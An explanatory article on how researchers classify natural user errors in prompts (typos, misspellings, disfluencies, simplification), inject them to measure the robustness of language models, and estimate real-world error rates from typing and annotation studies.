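# Natural user-side noise in prompts: how researchers classify spelling errors, disfluency and simplification, and how they inject them in controlled experiments

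## What user-side noise is and why researchers inject it

User-side noise consists of the unintended departures from clean written text that a user, a keyboard or a dictation tool introduces into a request to an AI system. A user may hit the wrong key, misspell a word or leave out a detail in a hurry, and dictation software may keep an "um". None of this is meant to mislead the system. Researchers study such noise because the tests that rank AI systems mostly consist of clean, edited text, and a system that does well on them may do worse on the messier requests of ordinary users. To find out, they usually take a clean question with a known answer, add noise to its wording in a controlled way and check whether the system still answers correctly.

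A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that have been further trained to follow instructions. A prompt is the text the model receives as input. *Position is Power* (2025) distinguishes system prompts, which set standing guidelines for a whole deployment, from user prompts, which contain the immediate request ("What should I cook?"). User-side noise occurs in the user prompt.

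A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model works on these rather than directly on letters. A common word such as "sheets" is often a single token, but the tokenizer usually splits the misspelling "sehets" into several. A typo that a human reader barely notices can therefore change the model's input a good deal.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key or another scoring rule. Accuracy is the proportion of those items on which the model's output is correct. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards agency, describes the single figure usually given for benchmark performance in the same way.

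### One question in six versions

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) apply every kind of error they simulate to one item from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The item is about a man called Miguel and his paper. The version below changes the original's time period from a month to 4 weeks, so that the answer, 2 × 30 × 4 = 240, does not depend on the length of the month.

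| Version | Prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week. Each pad has 30 sheets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
| Typing errors | Miguel uses 2 pads of paoer a week. Each pad has 30 sehets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
| Competence misspellings | Miguel uses 2 pads of papper a week. Each pad has 30 sheets. How meny sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
| Fillers | Um, Miguel uses 2 pads of, like, paper a week. Each pad has, uh, 30 sheets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
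| Simplified | 2 pads a week, 30 sheets each. How many sheets in 4 weeks? |
| Simplified, with a typing error | 2 pads a week, 30 sehets each. How many sheets in 4 weeks? |

In the second row, the writer knows both words but mistypes them. The letter "o" sits next to "p" on a QWERTY keyboard, and "sehets" has two letters in the wrong order. In the third row, the writer types the intended keys but does not know the spelling. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report this distinction from linguistics, where an "error" comes from lack of knowledge and a "mistake" from something like fatigue or carelessness. A competence misspelling is an "error" in this sense. The text alone does not always show which kind a misspelling is, which is a problem for any scheme that sorts by cause. Hu and colleagues produce "papper" by simulating a key held too long, but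 a writer who believes the word has a double p produces the same string.

Disfluencies are breaks in the flow of speech, such as fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. They can reach a prompt when somebody dictates it and the software transcribes the speech word for word.

Simplification means wording a request more briefly or plainly than the clean version. It fits the definition of noise least well because people often shorten on purpose, though they don't intend to leave out something the model needs. The simplified row drops Miguel and the word "paper", neither of which affects the answer. Someone in a hurry could just as naturally type "2 pads a week. How many sheets in 4 weeks?", which nobody could answer without knowing the size of a pad.

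### Noise, attacks and ordinary variation

A deliberate attack can look exactly like noise. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) gives the standard account, in which an attacker changes the input slightly, while preserving its meaning, to make the model fail. The difference is that an attacker chooses the edit, while a tired typist makes a slip by accident. The attacker can try many edits and keep the one that breaks the model, or can disguise a particular word, as a spammer does by replacing a letter with a look-alike digit to get past a filter.

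An attack test estimates how much a few deliberately chosen letter changes can hurt a model's performance, while a noise test estimates how much performance drops with the errors users ordinarily make. Researchers have not always kept the two separate. Sperduti and Moreo name four main benchmarks that test models on misspellings (AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++, PromptRobust and eBench), and all four take their misspellings from TextBugger, a program for generating attacks. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle ordinary typos. Some deliberate misspellings are not attacks either, such as "woooow" written for emphasis.

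Legitimate variation contains no error to correct. "Miguel gets through 2 pads of paper a week" is simply a paraphrase of the first sentence. Dialect and regional spelling, such as "labour" beside "labor", are also legitimate variation. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) object to the habit in language processing of treating all non-standard forms as noise and converting them to the standard before any analysis. They argue that these forms show where writers belong and how they want others to see them, and that converting them removes this information. Some test designs now separate variation from error. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) uses one version of a standard benchmark with simulated typos and another with simulated dialect. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, treats dialect and grammatical slips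 as separate conditions.

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) finds no universally accepted definition of noise. It describes one proposal that counts non-standard content as harmful noise if removing it improves a specific model's performance. That rule is easy to apply, but it makes the label depend on the model. The same dialect could be noise for a model that reads it badly but not for one that reads it well. Defining noise by the writer's intention avoids this. A rough test is whether the writer would want to change the text if someone pointed it out, which would make the typo "paoer" noise but not the British spelling "labour".

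The test does not settle every case. Luxembourgish has an official spelling, last revised in 2019. But as Lutgen and colleagues explain, schools do not teach it systematically and people write the language in many ways, so it is hard to say whether a spelling outside the official rules is a misspelling. English by second-language writers raises a similar difficulty, since a missing article may be a slip or a habit. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) generate such English by rule, and they present their prompts as experimental transformations, not as samples of how any community writes.

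### Hold the task fixed, change the surface

The basic experiment is a comparison. A researcher gives a model the clean question, gives the same model the same question with altered wording, and marks both answers against the same key. The alteration is a perturbation: a deliberate, recorded change that imitates noise. Repeating this over a whole benchmark yields two accuracies, and the cost of the error is the difference between them:

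loss = accuracy on the clean prompts − accuracy on the perturbed prompts

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 clean questions correctly, but only 140 after a researcher adds typing errors to them. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, from 75% to 70%. Each question is compared with its own altered copy, as a matched pair, and the task, model and marking stay the same, so the drop is due to either the changed wording or chance.

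All of this depends on the task staying the same. If a typo turns Miguel's 30 sheets into 39, the right answer becomes 312 but the answer key still has 240, so the scorer marks down a model that read the prompt correctly. Hu and colleagues therefore do not simulate typing errors in numbers. Words need more judgement, because editing a word can also change the question.

### What a clean score leaves out

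Benchmark designers have good reasons to prefer tidy text, since garbled questions are harder to mark and a fixed, clean wording lets different laboratories run the same test. But the resulting scores are evidence only about performance on tidy text. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If "similar" means equally well edited, even generalized accuracy does not measure performance on ordinary users' prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, advises evaluators to make prompt format and interaction style approximate real use as far as is practical.

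The gap can be wide in programming. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used a language model to label 718 requests that developers had typed to coding assistants and 1,229 problem statements from two standard coding benchmarks. The model classed 87% of the real requests as casual in style and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Coding may be an extreme case, because those benchmarks draw on public bug reports that people wrote for other developers to read.

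The way people write prompts also changes over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, analysed 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025 and found the later ones more indirect, implicit and fragmentary. A benchmark whose wording matched users' prompts when it was released can become less representative as those prompts change.

This complaint predates chat assistants. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) pointed out that research on question answering assumed perfectly formed questions, although real questions pass through keyboards, speech recognisers and translation systems, which each add their own errors. They also noted that many people with visual or motor impairments rely on voice entry. Since errors differ by channel and by person, a score on error-free questions could be a fairly good measure of the service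 a fast, accurate typist gets but a rather poor one for someone else.

A model's accuracy on clean text could also hold for all users, if their errors don't lower it. Or two models with equal scores on clean text may handle noise differently, in which case the clean benchmark misleads anyone choosing between them. Researchers have to measure accuracy on noisy text to tell these cases apart.

### Why make errors instead of collecting them

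One remedy is to test models on real, messy prompts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends including some real questions with minimal cleanup, because a test set of polished expert questions will miss important failures. Its test sets also include synthetic prompts, partly to provide companion versions for controlled comparison, which would be hard to do with real prompts alone.

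One reason researchers inject noise is to avoid having to work out the correct answers before scoring responses. Questions from real users come without those answers, but a benchmark item keeps its known answer when a researcher adds noise to it, as with Miguel's 240 sheets.

Another problem with collecting real misspellings is their frequency. They are relatively rare in real text, as Sperduti and Moreo note, so collectors scan large quantities and keep the passages that contain some. The resulting collection no longer reflects how often people misspell, and its error rate is fixed. Injection lets researchers choose the rate. For instance, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a test of models that make decisions about short messages, with keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words.

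Researchers also inject noise to separate its effect from other causes. Kim and colleagues observe that in benchmarks built from real coding sessions, the wording varies together with the task, the codebase and the difficulty. A badly spelled request may come from a less experienced user with an unusual problem, so a low score could be due to the spelling, the user's inexperience or the problem itself. Injection changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed.

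Injected errors can be unrealistic. A program that scatters random letters through a sentence may produce errors that no person would make, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) criticises earlier generators for paying little regard to keyboard layout and typing behaviour. Ravichander and colleagues used both generated typos and typos from three people who retyped the questions without being able to see, and so correct, their input. Injecting an error shows how a model responds to one specified change, but establishing whether and how often users make that change requires separate evidence.

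Researchers have to choose which errors to inject, at what rate, and whether to combine them. These are also things one would want to know about a model in use. The choice of error matters because a swapped letter, an "um" and a missing clause damage a prompt in different ways. The rate matters because the drop in performance when every second word is misspelled doesn't show how much a single error would hurt.

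Researchers also inject noise to study how different kinds of error combine. Liu and colleagues observe that earlier studies usually examined second-language grammar and typing errors separately, although real prompts may contain both, and they ask whether a model's behaviour under each alone describes its behaviour under the two together. The combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses. It can be larger when one change makes another harder to repair. In the full Miguel question, "sehets" is easy to repair, partly because the next sentence spells "sheets" correctly, but the shortened request "2 pads a week, 30 sehets each. Total in 4 weeks?" removes that clue. The combined loss can also be smaller, because a question that the model already gets wrong due to one error cannot be lost again when another is added.

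## How researchers classify the errors users make

Researchers classify user errors in several ways that do not match. Some sort errors by the edit that turns the correct text into the faulty text. Others sort them by cause, by the amount of text affected, or by whether the user typed or spoke. Most lists made for testing language models mix these criteria, so a label such as "typos" covers different errors in different studies.

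### The edit and its cause

The oldest scheme still in use comes from work on spelling correction. In 1964 Fred Damerau, a researcher at IBM, described four simple errors: leaving a letter out (deletion), adding one (insertion), typing one letter in place of another (substitution) and reversing two neighbouring letters (transposition). The Damerau–Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of these edits that turns one into the other. For example, "sehets" is one edit away from "sheets", but the plain Levenshtein distance is two because it doesn't include transposition.

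Hu and colleagues based their keyboard errors on these edits. Hitting a neighbouring key is a substitution, pressing two keys in the wrong order is a transposition, and doubling a letter or hitting an extra key is an insertion. Their only deletion is a missed space, as in "aweek". They do not test dropped letters, as in "shets", although a dropped letter is one of Damerau's four basic errors.

A program can sort errors this way by comparing two strings, without any information about the writer, but the edit doesn't show what caused the error. Karen Kukich sorted errors by cause in a 1992 survey, *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*. Kukich called slips typographic errors ("teh") and competence misspellings cognitive errors ("recieve"). Phonetic errors are cognitive errors that sound right when read aloud, such as "nacherly" for "naturally".

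Spelling errors with different causes can involve the same edit. "Recieve" and "sehets" are both single transpositions, but the first comes from not knowing the spelling and the second from haste. The number of edits also doesn't determine how hard a word is to read, since "flite" is three edits from "flight" and most readers understand it at once. The cause matters to experimenters because it affects whether an error repeats. Someone who believes that "papper" is correct will write it every time, whereas a slip usually spoils one occurrence and leaves the others intact for the model to use. A generator that misspells each word independently therefore imitates slips better than ignorance.

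Kukich also separated non-word errors from real-word errors. "Paoer" is in no dictionary, so a spelling checker can flag it. "Weak" typed for "week" passes the same check, and a reader can detect it only from the sentence around it.

### How much text, and by what route

Hu and colleagues observe that most research on altered prompts groups the alterations by the amount of text they change. Character-level changes misspell words, word-level changes substitute synonyms or shuffle word order, and sentence-level changes paraphrase the request or add irrelevant text. This division suits programmers because changing a letter takes a few lines of code, while rewording a sentence usually takes a language model. The levels can overlap. For example, a missed space changes one character but merges two words.

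Their own suite of altered prompts, HIVE, is organized by input channel instead: keyboard, voice or copy-paste. Six operators imitate typing and eleven imitate speech, while copy-paste leaves the question unchanged and serves as the clean condition. Within voice, they separate registers from rewrites. A register is a way of saying the question aloud, either as casual conversation or as a prepared talk. A rewrite is what an AI dictation tool sends after tidying the speaker's words. The distinction shows which problems a developer could fix, since developers can change how the tool rewrites speech but not how people talk. The remaining voice operators delete the fillers from a transcript or add one transcript feature to clean text, such as numbers written as words.

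Channel describes how a real prompt was entered, however, and an experimenter's edit has no channel. Hu and colleagues place homophones and dropped articles under voice, but people who type also write "weak" for "week" and leave out "the". A loss measured on such edits applies equally to people who speak and people who type. Pasted text can also be noisy. *perturber*, a catalogue of prompt alterations from IBM Research (Tran, 2026), includes the hard line breaks that come with text pasted from an email and the loss of formatting marks when someone copies a rendered page.

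### The parts of a disfluency

A speaker cannot delete a wrong word as a typist can before sending, so the word stays in the transcript next to its correction. Neither edit operations nor unit size describes this pattern well. The usual description comes from Elizabeth Shriberg's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Preliminaries to a Theory of Speech Disfluencies*. In the spoken question "How many pads, uh, I mean, sheets does he use?", "pads" is the reparandum, the part the speaker wants to replace. "Uh, I mean" is the editing phrase, which Shriberg calls the interregnum, and "sheets" is the repair. A listener recovers the intended question by discarding the reparandum and the interregnum.

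The common kinds of disfluency differ in which of these parts they contain:

| Kind | Part to be replaced | Editing phrase | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler: "Um, how many sheets" | none | um | none |
| Repetition: "How many, how many sheets" | how many | none | how many |
| Self-correction: "How many pads, uh, I mean, sheets" | pads | uh, I mean | sheets |
| False start: "Does he, um, how many sheets" | does he | um | none, as the speaker begins a new sentence |

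Deleting "um", "uh" and "I mean" restores a sentence whose only disfluencies are fillers. The same deletion turns the self-correction into "How many pads sheets", which is worse than the original because it removes the clue that the speaker was correcting a word. Mistakes matter more when the correction involves a number. "Each pad has 20, no, 30 sheets" contains two values, and a model has to use the sentence's structure to work out which one the speaker meant. An experiment that only inserts fillers therefore gives little evidence about how a model handles people who correct themselves mid-sentence.

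### The dialogue scheme and its "typos"

A widely copied list of user errors includes typos, speech errors, simplification, verbosity and paraphrase. It goes back to *RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for task-oriented dialogue systems, which help users do things like find a restaurant or book a train. The researchers argued that existing test dialogues were based on a "perfect" user who is always precise and concise, and they added four "language variations". Paraphrase means restating the message in other words, verbosity means using more words than needed, and simplification means using fewer. They wrote that typos "often result from illegitimate abbreviations".

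Peng and colleagues' example of a user who makes typos opens with "want to tour a college in center, whats available" and later asks "Plz tell me addr and postcode of that college". These lines contain abbreviations, a missing apostrophe and missing small words, but no accidentally mistyped words. Peng and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, one user turn with the conversation so far, and asked for paraphrased, misspelled, wordier and simpler versions of it. The workers therefore wrote the typos on request, which helps explain why the example has no accidental ones.

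To produce speech errors, Peng and colleagues turned the text into synthetic speech, added background noise and ran a speech recogniser over it, aiming for a word error rate of 30%. The recogniser transcribed "entrance fee" as "entrance phi" and "postcode" as "postcard". The spoken prompts that Hu and colleagues simulate contain fillers and false starts but no acoustic confusions. Two studies can therefore both report a loss from "speech" while testing almost entirely different errors.

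Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, carried the scheme over to language models. They took 30 clean requests from RADDLE, together with noisy requests of all five types, and labelled them by hand for slot filling, the task of marking which words name a city, a price or an artist. They named the resulting test set Noise-LLM. Its definitions follow RADDLE closely:

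- Typos come from "non-standard abbreviations".
- Speech errors come from the recognition and synthesis of speech.
- Simplification means concise wording.
- Verbosity means redundant wording.
- Paraphrase means different words that reflect the user's language habits.

Dong and colleagues then grouped the types by linguistic unit, with typos at the character level, speech errors at the word level and the other three at the sentence level.

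Calling an abbreviation such as "plz" a typo is odd, because the writer intends it and would see nothing to correct. Judged by intention, it is closer to simplification or legitimate variation. The label also affects how researchers explain a result. ChatGPT's F1 score, which falls when a model misses labels or adds false ones, dropped from 71.4 on the clean requests to 40.7 on the typos, the largest drop of the five. Dong and colleagues suggest that typos distort the names the model has to find. But Peng and colleagues had told their workers to copy those names exactly. If the workers complied, the typos were in the surrounding words, and distorted names cannot be the main explanation.

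Dong and colleagues also use "typos" in a second sense. The word refers to human-written shorthand in one half of the study, but for a test of mixed errors they started from a different set of requests and had a program make character-level changes.

Other dialogue researchers use different categories. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, listed seven types of noise based on traffic from a working chatbot service at Amazon: abbreviations ("San Jose 2 NYC"), casing, misspellings ("book a flite"), morphological variants ("start booking" for "book"), paraphrases, punctuation and synonyms. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, use three broad categories: language variety, speech characteristics and noise perturbation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating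 and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the wider field, put spelling and grammar errors under "adversarial robustness", which they define by intentional manipulation of prompts, so their scheme groups accidental errors with deliberate attacks.

### A list built for coding prompts

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier tests of coding models altered prompts almost at random, in ways that might never happen in practice. They wanted a list of changes that programmers would recognise, and they described each step of building it.

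The researchers first searched Google Scholar for six phrases, such as "robustness code generation", and checked the top 20 results for each. They found 35 relevant papers this way and eight more in those papers' reference lists. Of the 43 papers, 28 were preprints. Two of the researchers separately listed every category of change they could derive from the papers and from their own experience with coding models. They pooled the lists and independently marked whether each category was clear and relevant to a description of a coding task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing the disagreements and merging similar entries, they had 25 categories.

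Next they surveyed practitioners. After a pilot with five people, they sent an anonymous online survey to contacts at Microsoft, Ericsson, Morgan Stanley, Huawei and several research institutions, who passed it on to colleagues. For each category, respondents saw an example and answered "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" when asked whether such a change was natural and could occur when people use language models to write code. Of the 57 people who replied, five had never generated code with a language model, which left 52 valid responses.

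Chen and colleagues kept the 18 categories for which "Yes" was the most common answer and grouped them by operation:

| Group | Categories kept |
| --- | --- |
| Addition | extra space outside a word, extra space inside a word, repeated word, repeated character |
| Deletion | missing character, preposition, determiner (such as "the") or space |
| Editing | keyboard typo, extra capital letter, wrong verb person, active or passive voice, wrong word class, synonym |
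| Swap | two adjacent characters, two adjacent words |
| Paraphrasing | rephrased sentence, command turned into a question |

Support ranged from 96.2% for synonyms to 50.0% for repeated words and for swapped words. Half is not a strict majority, and with 52 respondents, a few different answers could have removed those two. The rejections were clearer, with more than 70% of respondents answering "No" to replacing a character at random and to three ways of scrambling letters within a word, all of which earlier robustness studies had used. Respondents also rejected inserting synonyms, attaching web links and adding questions such as "what is what".

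A survey like this can filter out changes that practitioners find absurd, but it cannot show how often the others occur, because respondents judged plausibility and nobody examined their prompts. Writers may rarely notice when they repeat "to" but easily recall common synonyms. Respondents also judged each category from an example, so their approval does not cover every change a program makes in that category. When two of the researchers inspected their own program's synonym substitutions on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, they rated only 21% as natural. One substitution changed "odd digits" to "queer digits".

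The survey also could not easily reveal what the list lacked. Respondents could leave comments, but the questions came from research papers and two researchers' experience. The final list has no category for fillers, abbreviations or requests that omit necessary detail, although Kim and colleagues found that most real coding requests state the problem and little else. The sample was narrow too. It came through professional contacts, a third of the respondents were researchers, and only four of the original 57 lived in Europe.

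### Two lists from 2026

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) group changes by the part of the prompt they affect. They say they use four categories but list six: word manipulation, prompt augmentation, prompt padding, paraphrasing, changes specific to mathematics, and changes specific to code. Their main results use the first four. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. This grouping is useful for studying which features of a prompt affect a score, but less suited to studying user error because it includes changes, such as adding a persona, that people rarely make by accident.

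Word manipulation is the group that matters most for user-side noise. It contains typos, dropped stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), spaces around punctuation, long runs of spaces between words, merged words and split words. For Claude 4.5 Opus, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the average loss across these types was 3.2 percentage points. Losses ranged from 0.2 points for spaces around punctuation to 6.5 for runs of spaces, with typos at 4.3. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single type, and it would have been lower if Romanou and colleagues had included another harmless type of spacing.

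Tran's catalogue is much finer, with 68 perturbations in 11 families. Tran points out that "typos" can mean different edits in different studies, and aims to standardise perturbations with named, fixed definitions that any researcher can call from a program. Even in this catalogue, several entries cover typing errors. One makes plain character-level changes, and another, "realistic typos", mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings, phonetic spellings and missed spaces. A third has a language model rewrite the text with human-looking typos, and a fourth drops apostrophes.

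These families still reflect choices that other researchers make differently. The word-level family includes rule-generated letter typos and dropped stop words, while the character family covers changes of case, accents and look-alike symbols. Dong and colleagues put typos at character level. Simplification falls under paraphrasing and means plainer language at a lower reading level, whereas in RADDLE it means fewer words. A prompt that becomes both plainer and longer is therefore simplified by the first definition but not the second. Tran marks as "in scope" any natural change that a user could make without altering the meaning, but the label also covers letters swapped for identical-looking ones from another alphabet, which hardly anyone types by mistake. Neither Tran nor Romanou and colleagues have a category for disfluency.

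### Errors that fall between categories

The table below classifies six errors under each scheme, using the nearest category when none fits exactly. A dash means the scheme has no suitable category.

| Scheme | Slip: "paoer" | Homophone: "a weak" | Dropped article: "on pad" | Abbreviation: "plz" | Filler: "um" | Shortened request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit operation | substitution | substitution | deletion | deletions and a substitution | insertion | many deletions |
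| Cause | slip | slip, ignorance or mishearing | haste or habit | choice | hesitation | choice |
| Size of unit | character | character or word | word | character or word | word | sentence |
| Peng and colleagues; Dong and colleagues | typos | speech errors | typos or simplification | typos | – | simplification |
| Sengupta and colleagues | misspellings | misspellings | – | abbreviations | – | paraphrases |
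| Chen and colleagues | keyboard typo | – | determiner deletion | – | – | rephrased sentence |
| Hu and colleagues | keyboard | voice | voice | – | voice | voice (rewrite) |
| Romanou and colleagues | word manipulation | – | word manipulation | – | – | paraphrasing |
| Tran | word level | word level | word level | character (dropped vowels) | – | paraphrasing |

Researchers classify a homophone error by its presumed source. A speech recogniser that writes "weak" for "week" and a typist who confuses the two spellings produce the same text, so a model cannot respond to them differently. Attributing worse performance to speech relies on the label, because the text supports only a claim about homophones.

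Studies that drop articles differ in which other words they remove. Hu and colleagues removed every second function word, meaning articles and prepositions, and average accuracy on each of their six benchmarks stayed within one point of the clean score. Romanou and colleagues removed stop words, and every model they tested lost 3.9 to 8.3 points. The benchmarks and scoring methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in results may come largely from the word lists. A typical stop-word list also contains words such as "not" and "which", and removing one of those can change the question. Tran's version deliberately keeps question, negation and logic words.

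Abbreviations offer the clearest evidence that merging categories can hide a result. Sengupta and colleagues tested a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, on requests for flight information. It identified the user's intent in 97.9% of clean requests, 97.4% of those with misspellings and 85.5% of those with abbreviations. The abbreviated set had only 99 requests, against 893 misspelled ones, and present-day models may well handle both better. Still, a study that counted misspellings and abbreviations together as "typos", as the dialogue scheme does, would have reported a drop in accuracy somewhere between the two, depending mainly on how many abbreviations the test writers used.

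## How often real users make these errors

Experimenters who misspell 10% or 40% of the words in a prompt are guessing at how people type, and the performance loss they measure reflects ordinary use only if the guess is roughly right. Researchers in typing, language teaching and speech have counted real errors, but very few people have counted them in prompts. Their units range from characters and keypresses to whole messages, so the figures must be converted to errors per 100 words before they can be compared.

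### Copying sentences on a keyboard

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest record of typing on desktop and laptop keyboards. The researchers put a test on a commercial typing website, where 168,960 visitors each copied 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. The software logged every keypress, so the data include both the errors people left in the finished text and their attempts to correct others.

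To measure the errors left, Dhakal and colleagues took the plain Levenshtein distance between the sentence on screen and the sentence typed, and divided it by the length of the longer one. The average was 1.17%. Text-entry researchers count any five characters as a word, which gives:

1.17 errors per 100 characters × 5 characters per word ≈ 5.9 errors per 100 words

The share of misspelled words must be somewhat lower, since one word can contain several errors and this measure counts a transposition as two errors. The fastest tenth of typists left 3.6 errors per 100 words, compared with 8.9 for the slowest tenth.

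Corrected errors are harder to count. Backspace and Delete made up 6.31% of keypresses. At 1.17 keypresses per character, 100 words (500 characters) take about 585 presses, of which roughly 37 are deletions. The number of errors is lower, because someone who notices a slip four letters later has to press Backspace several times. Dhakal and colleagues provide a closer estimate by analysing the corrected and uncorrected errors of 783 participants together. They typed a wrong character 1.65% of the time, omitted one 0.80% of the time and added one 0.67% of the time. The total of 3.12% is 15.6 errors per 100 words, so typists seem to remove more than half of their errors before anyone else sees the text. An experimenter who injects errors at the rate people make them while typing will therefore give the model far more errors than users do.

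Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, ran almost the same test on phones, using the same sentences, with 37,370 volunteers. In the finished text, 2.34% of characters were wrong, or 11.7 errors per 100 words, twice the desktop figure. Phone users also pressed Backspace less often, 1.89 times per sentence compared with 2.29 on desktop, possibly because fixing a mistake on a small screen takes more effort. They give no rate for corrected errors. The usual calculation doesn't work when autocorrect changes several letters without a keypress.

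People who used only autocorrect left errors in 2.4% of characters, about the same as the 2.3% for people who used no typing aid. They typed faster, at 43 words per minute against 35, so they may have hurried and relied on the phone to fix their mistakes. Among participants who used any typing aid, the phone automatically changed 8% of words on average. Autocorrect can also turn a harmless typo into a real-word error, which experiments that inject only non-words leave out.

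Both tests probably underestimate the errors in prompts. Participants could see the correct spelling, so they rarely had to guess at it, and they had no reason to abbreviate. They had also come to a typing website to test their typing. Their average age was about 24, and 72% of the desktop group had taken a typing course. On phones, only 19% of the people who started the test finished it, and Palin and colleagues excluded anyone over 61.

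Everyday phone typing may contain many more errors than typing in the test. Palin and colleagues cite a field study in which Komninos and colleagues logged the typing of 12 people for 28 days. A typical session had about 34 keystrokes and 1.98 uncorrected words. At five keystrokes per word, a session was about 6.8 words long, which gives about 29 uncorrected words per 100. Twelve people are too few to establish a rate, and the test counted wrong characters rather than uncorrected words, but the difference between the two figures is large.

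### Which errors survive

Typists notice some kinds of error more readily than others. Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write their own sentences about photographs. They disabled the mouse and arrow keys in the text box, so workers could only correct a word by backspacing. From the keystroke logs they recovered 44,104 English pairs of a word before and after correction. They compared these with 10,608 pairs from published lists of common misspellings, which stood in for errors that writers fail to notice.

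Substituted letters dominated the errors that workers caught, which tended to be at the beginning or end of a word. The errors in the lists were mostly in the middle of a word, and missing letters were the most common kind. Many listed words lacked one of two repeated letters ("tomorow") or had one vowel in place of another ("visable"). This suggests that a generator that favours substitutions and never drops a letter, like the keyboard operators of Hu and colleagues, is better at imitating the errors people fix than the errors they send.

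One weakness of this comparison is that people compile misspelling lists partly to help poor spellers, so the lists contain many errors by people who don't know the correct spelling. The lists also don't show how often anyone makes each error. Palin and colleagues examined finished text directly and found that 56% of the errors left in it were substitutions and 33% were omissions. Baba and Suzuki don't report the number of errors per word, so their study is evidence about the mix of errors but not the rate.

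### Corrections on Wikipedia

Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so a program can find words that one editor typed and another later changed. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, inspected 320,000 pages and kept pairs of words exactly one edit apart. The resulting collection, WikiTypo, has 9,370 English pairs, 15,000 German pairs and 3,300 Hindi pairs, as well as pairs in Spanish, French and Turkish.

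People typed these strings, which is an advantage over errors generated by a program. But the filter, which also uses plain Levenshtein distance, excludes transpositions such as "sehets" and most phonetic spellings. It also admits changes that were never typos. An earlier project of the same kind, *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022), warns that many Wikipedia edits change facts, such as dates. In one of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' own examples, the German "hören" (to hear) becomes "hörten" (heard). Both are correct words, and the edit looks the same whether the editor changed the tense or fixed a typo.

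WikiTypo also has no error rate, since it records the wrong words but not the number of correct ones around them. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues therefore had to choose a rate when they injected its errors into test questions, although the errors themselves are mostly real. They altered at most a fifth of the words in a sentence, and never more than four. In the two test sets that used WikiTypo, this changed 9% to 15% of words, depending on the language. The English rate was 14%, more than twice the rate of errors that desktop typists leave uncorrected.

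### Essays with marked corrections

Developers of grammar-correction software use texts in which annotators have marked and corrected the errors, and these do give a rate. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, compared ten such collections. They give the percentage of tokens in error, where a token is a word or a punctuation mark and not the word piece that a language model's tokenizer produces. Assuming ten punctuation marks per 100 words, 100 words make 110 tokens, and multiplying by 1.1 converts the figures:

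| Writers | Tokens in error | Errors per 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, native-speaking students | 4.7% | 5.2 |
| English, second-language learners (three collections) | 6.6%, 11.5%, 11.7% | 7.3, 12.7, 12.9 |
| Czech, native-speaking students | 5.8% | 6.4 |
| Czech, native speakers in web discussions | 15.6% | 17.2 |
| Czech, second-language learners | 22.1% | 24.3 |

The annotators marked articles, word endings, word order and punctuation as well as spelling, so these rates are too high for an experiment that injects only typos. The English figure for native speakers comes from only 988 sentences. The Czech web discussions are the closest of these texts to casual prompts, and their error rate is nearly three times that of the Czech students. Some of the extra errors may not be mistakes, since Czech writers often leave out accent marks on purpose online.

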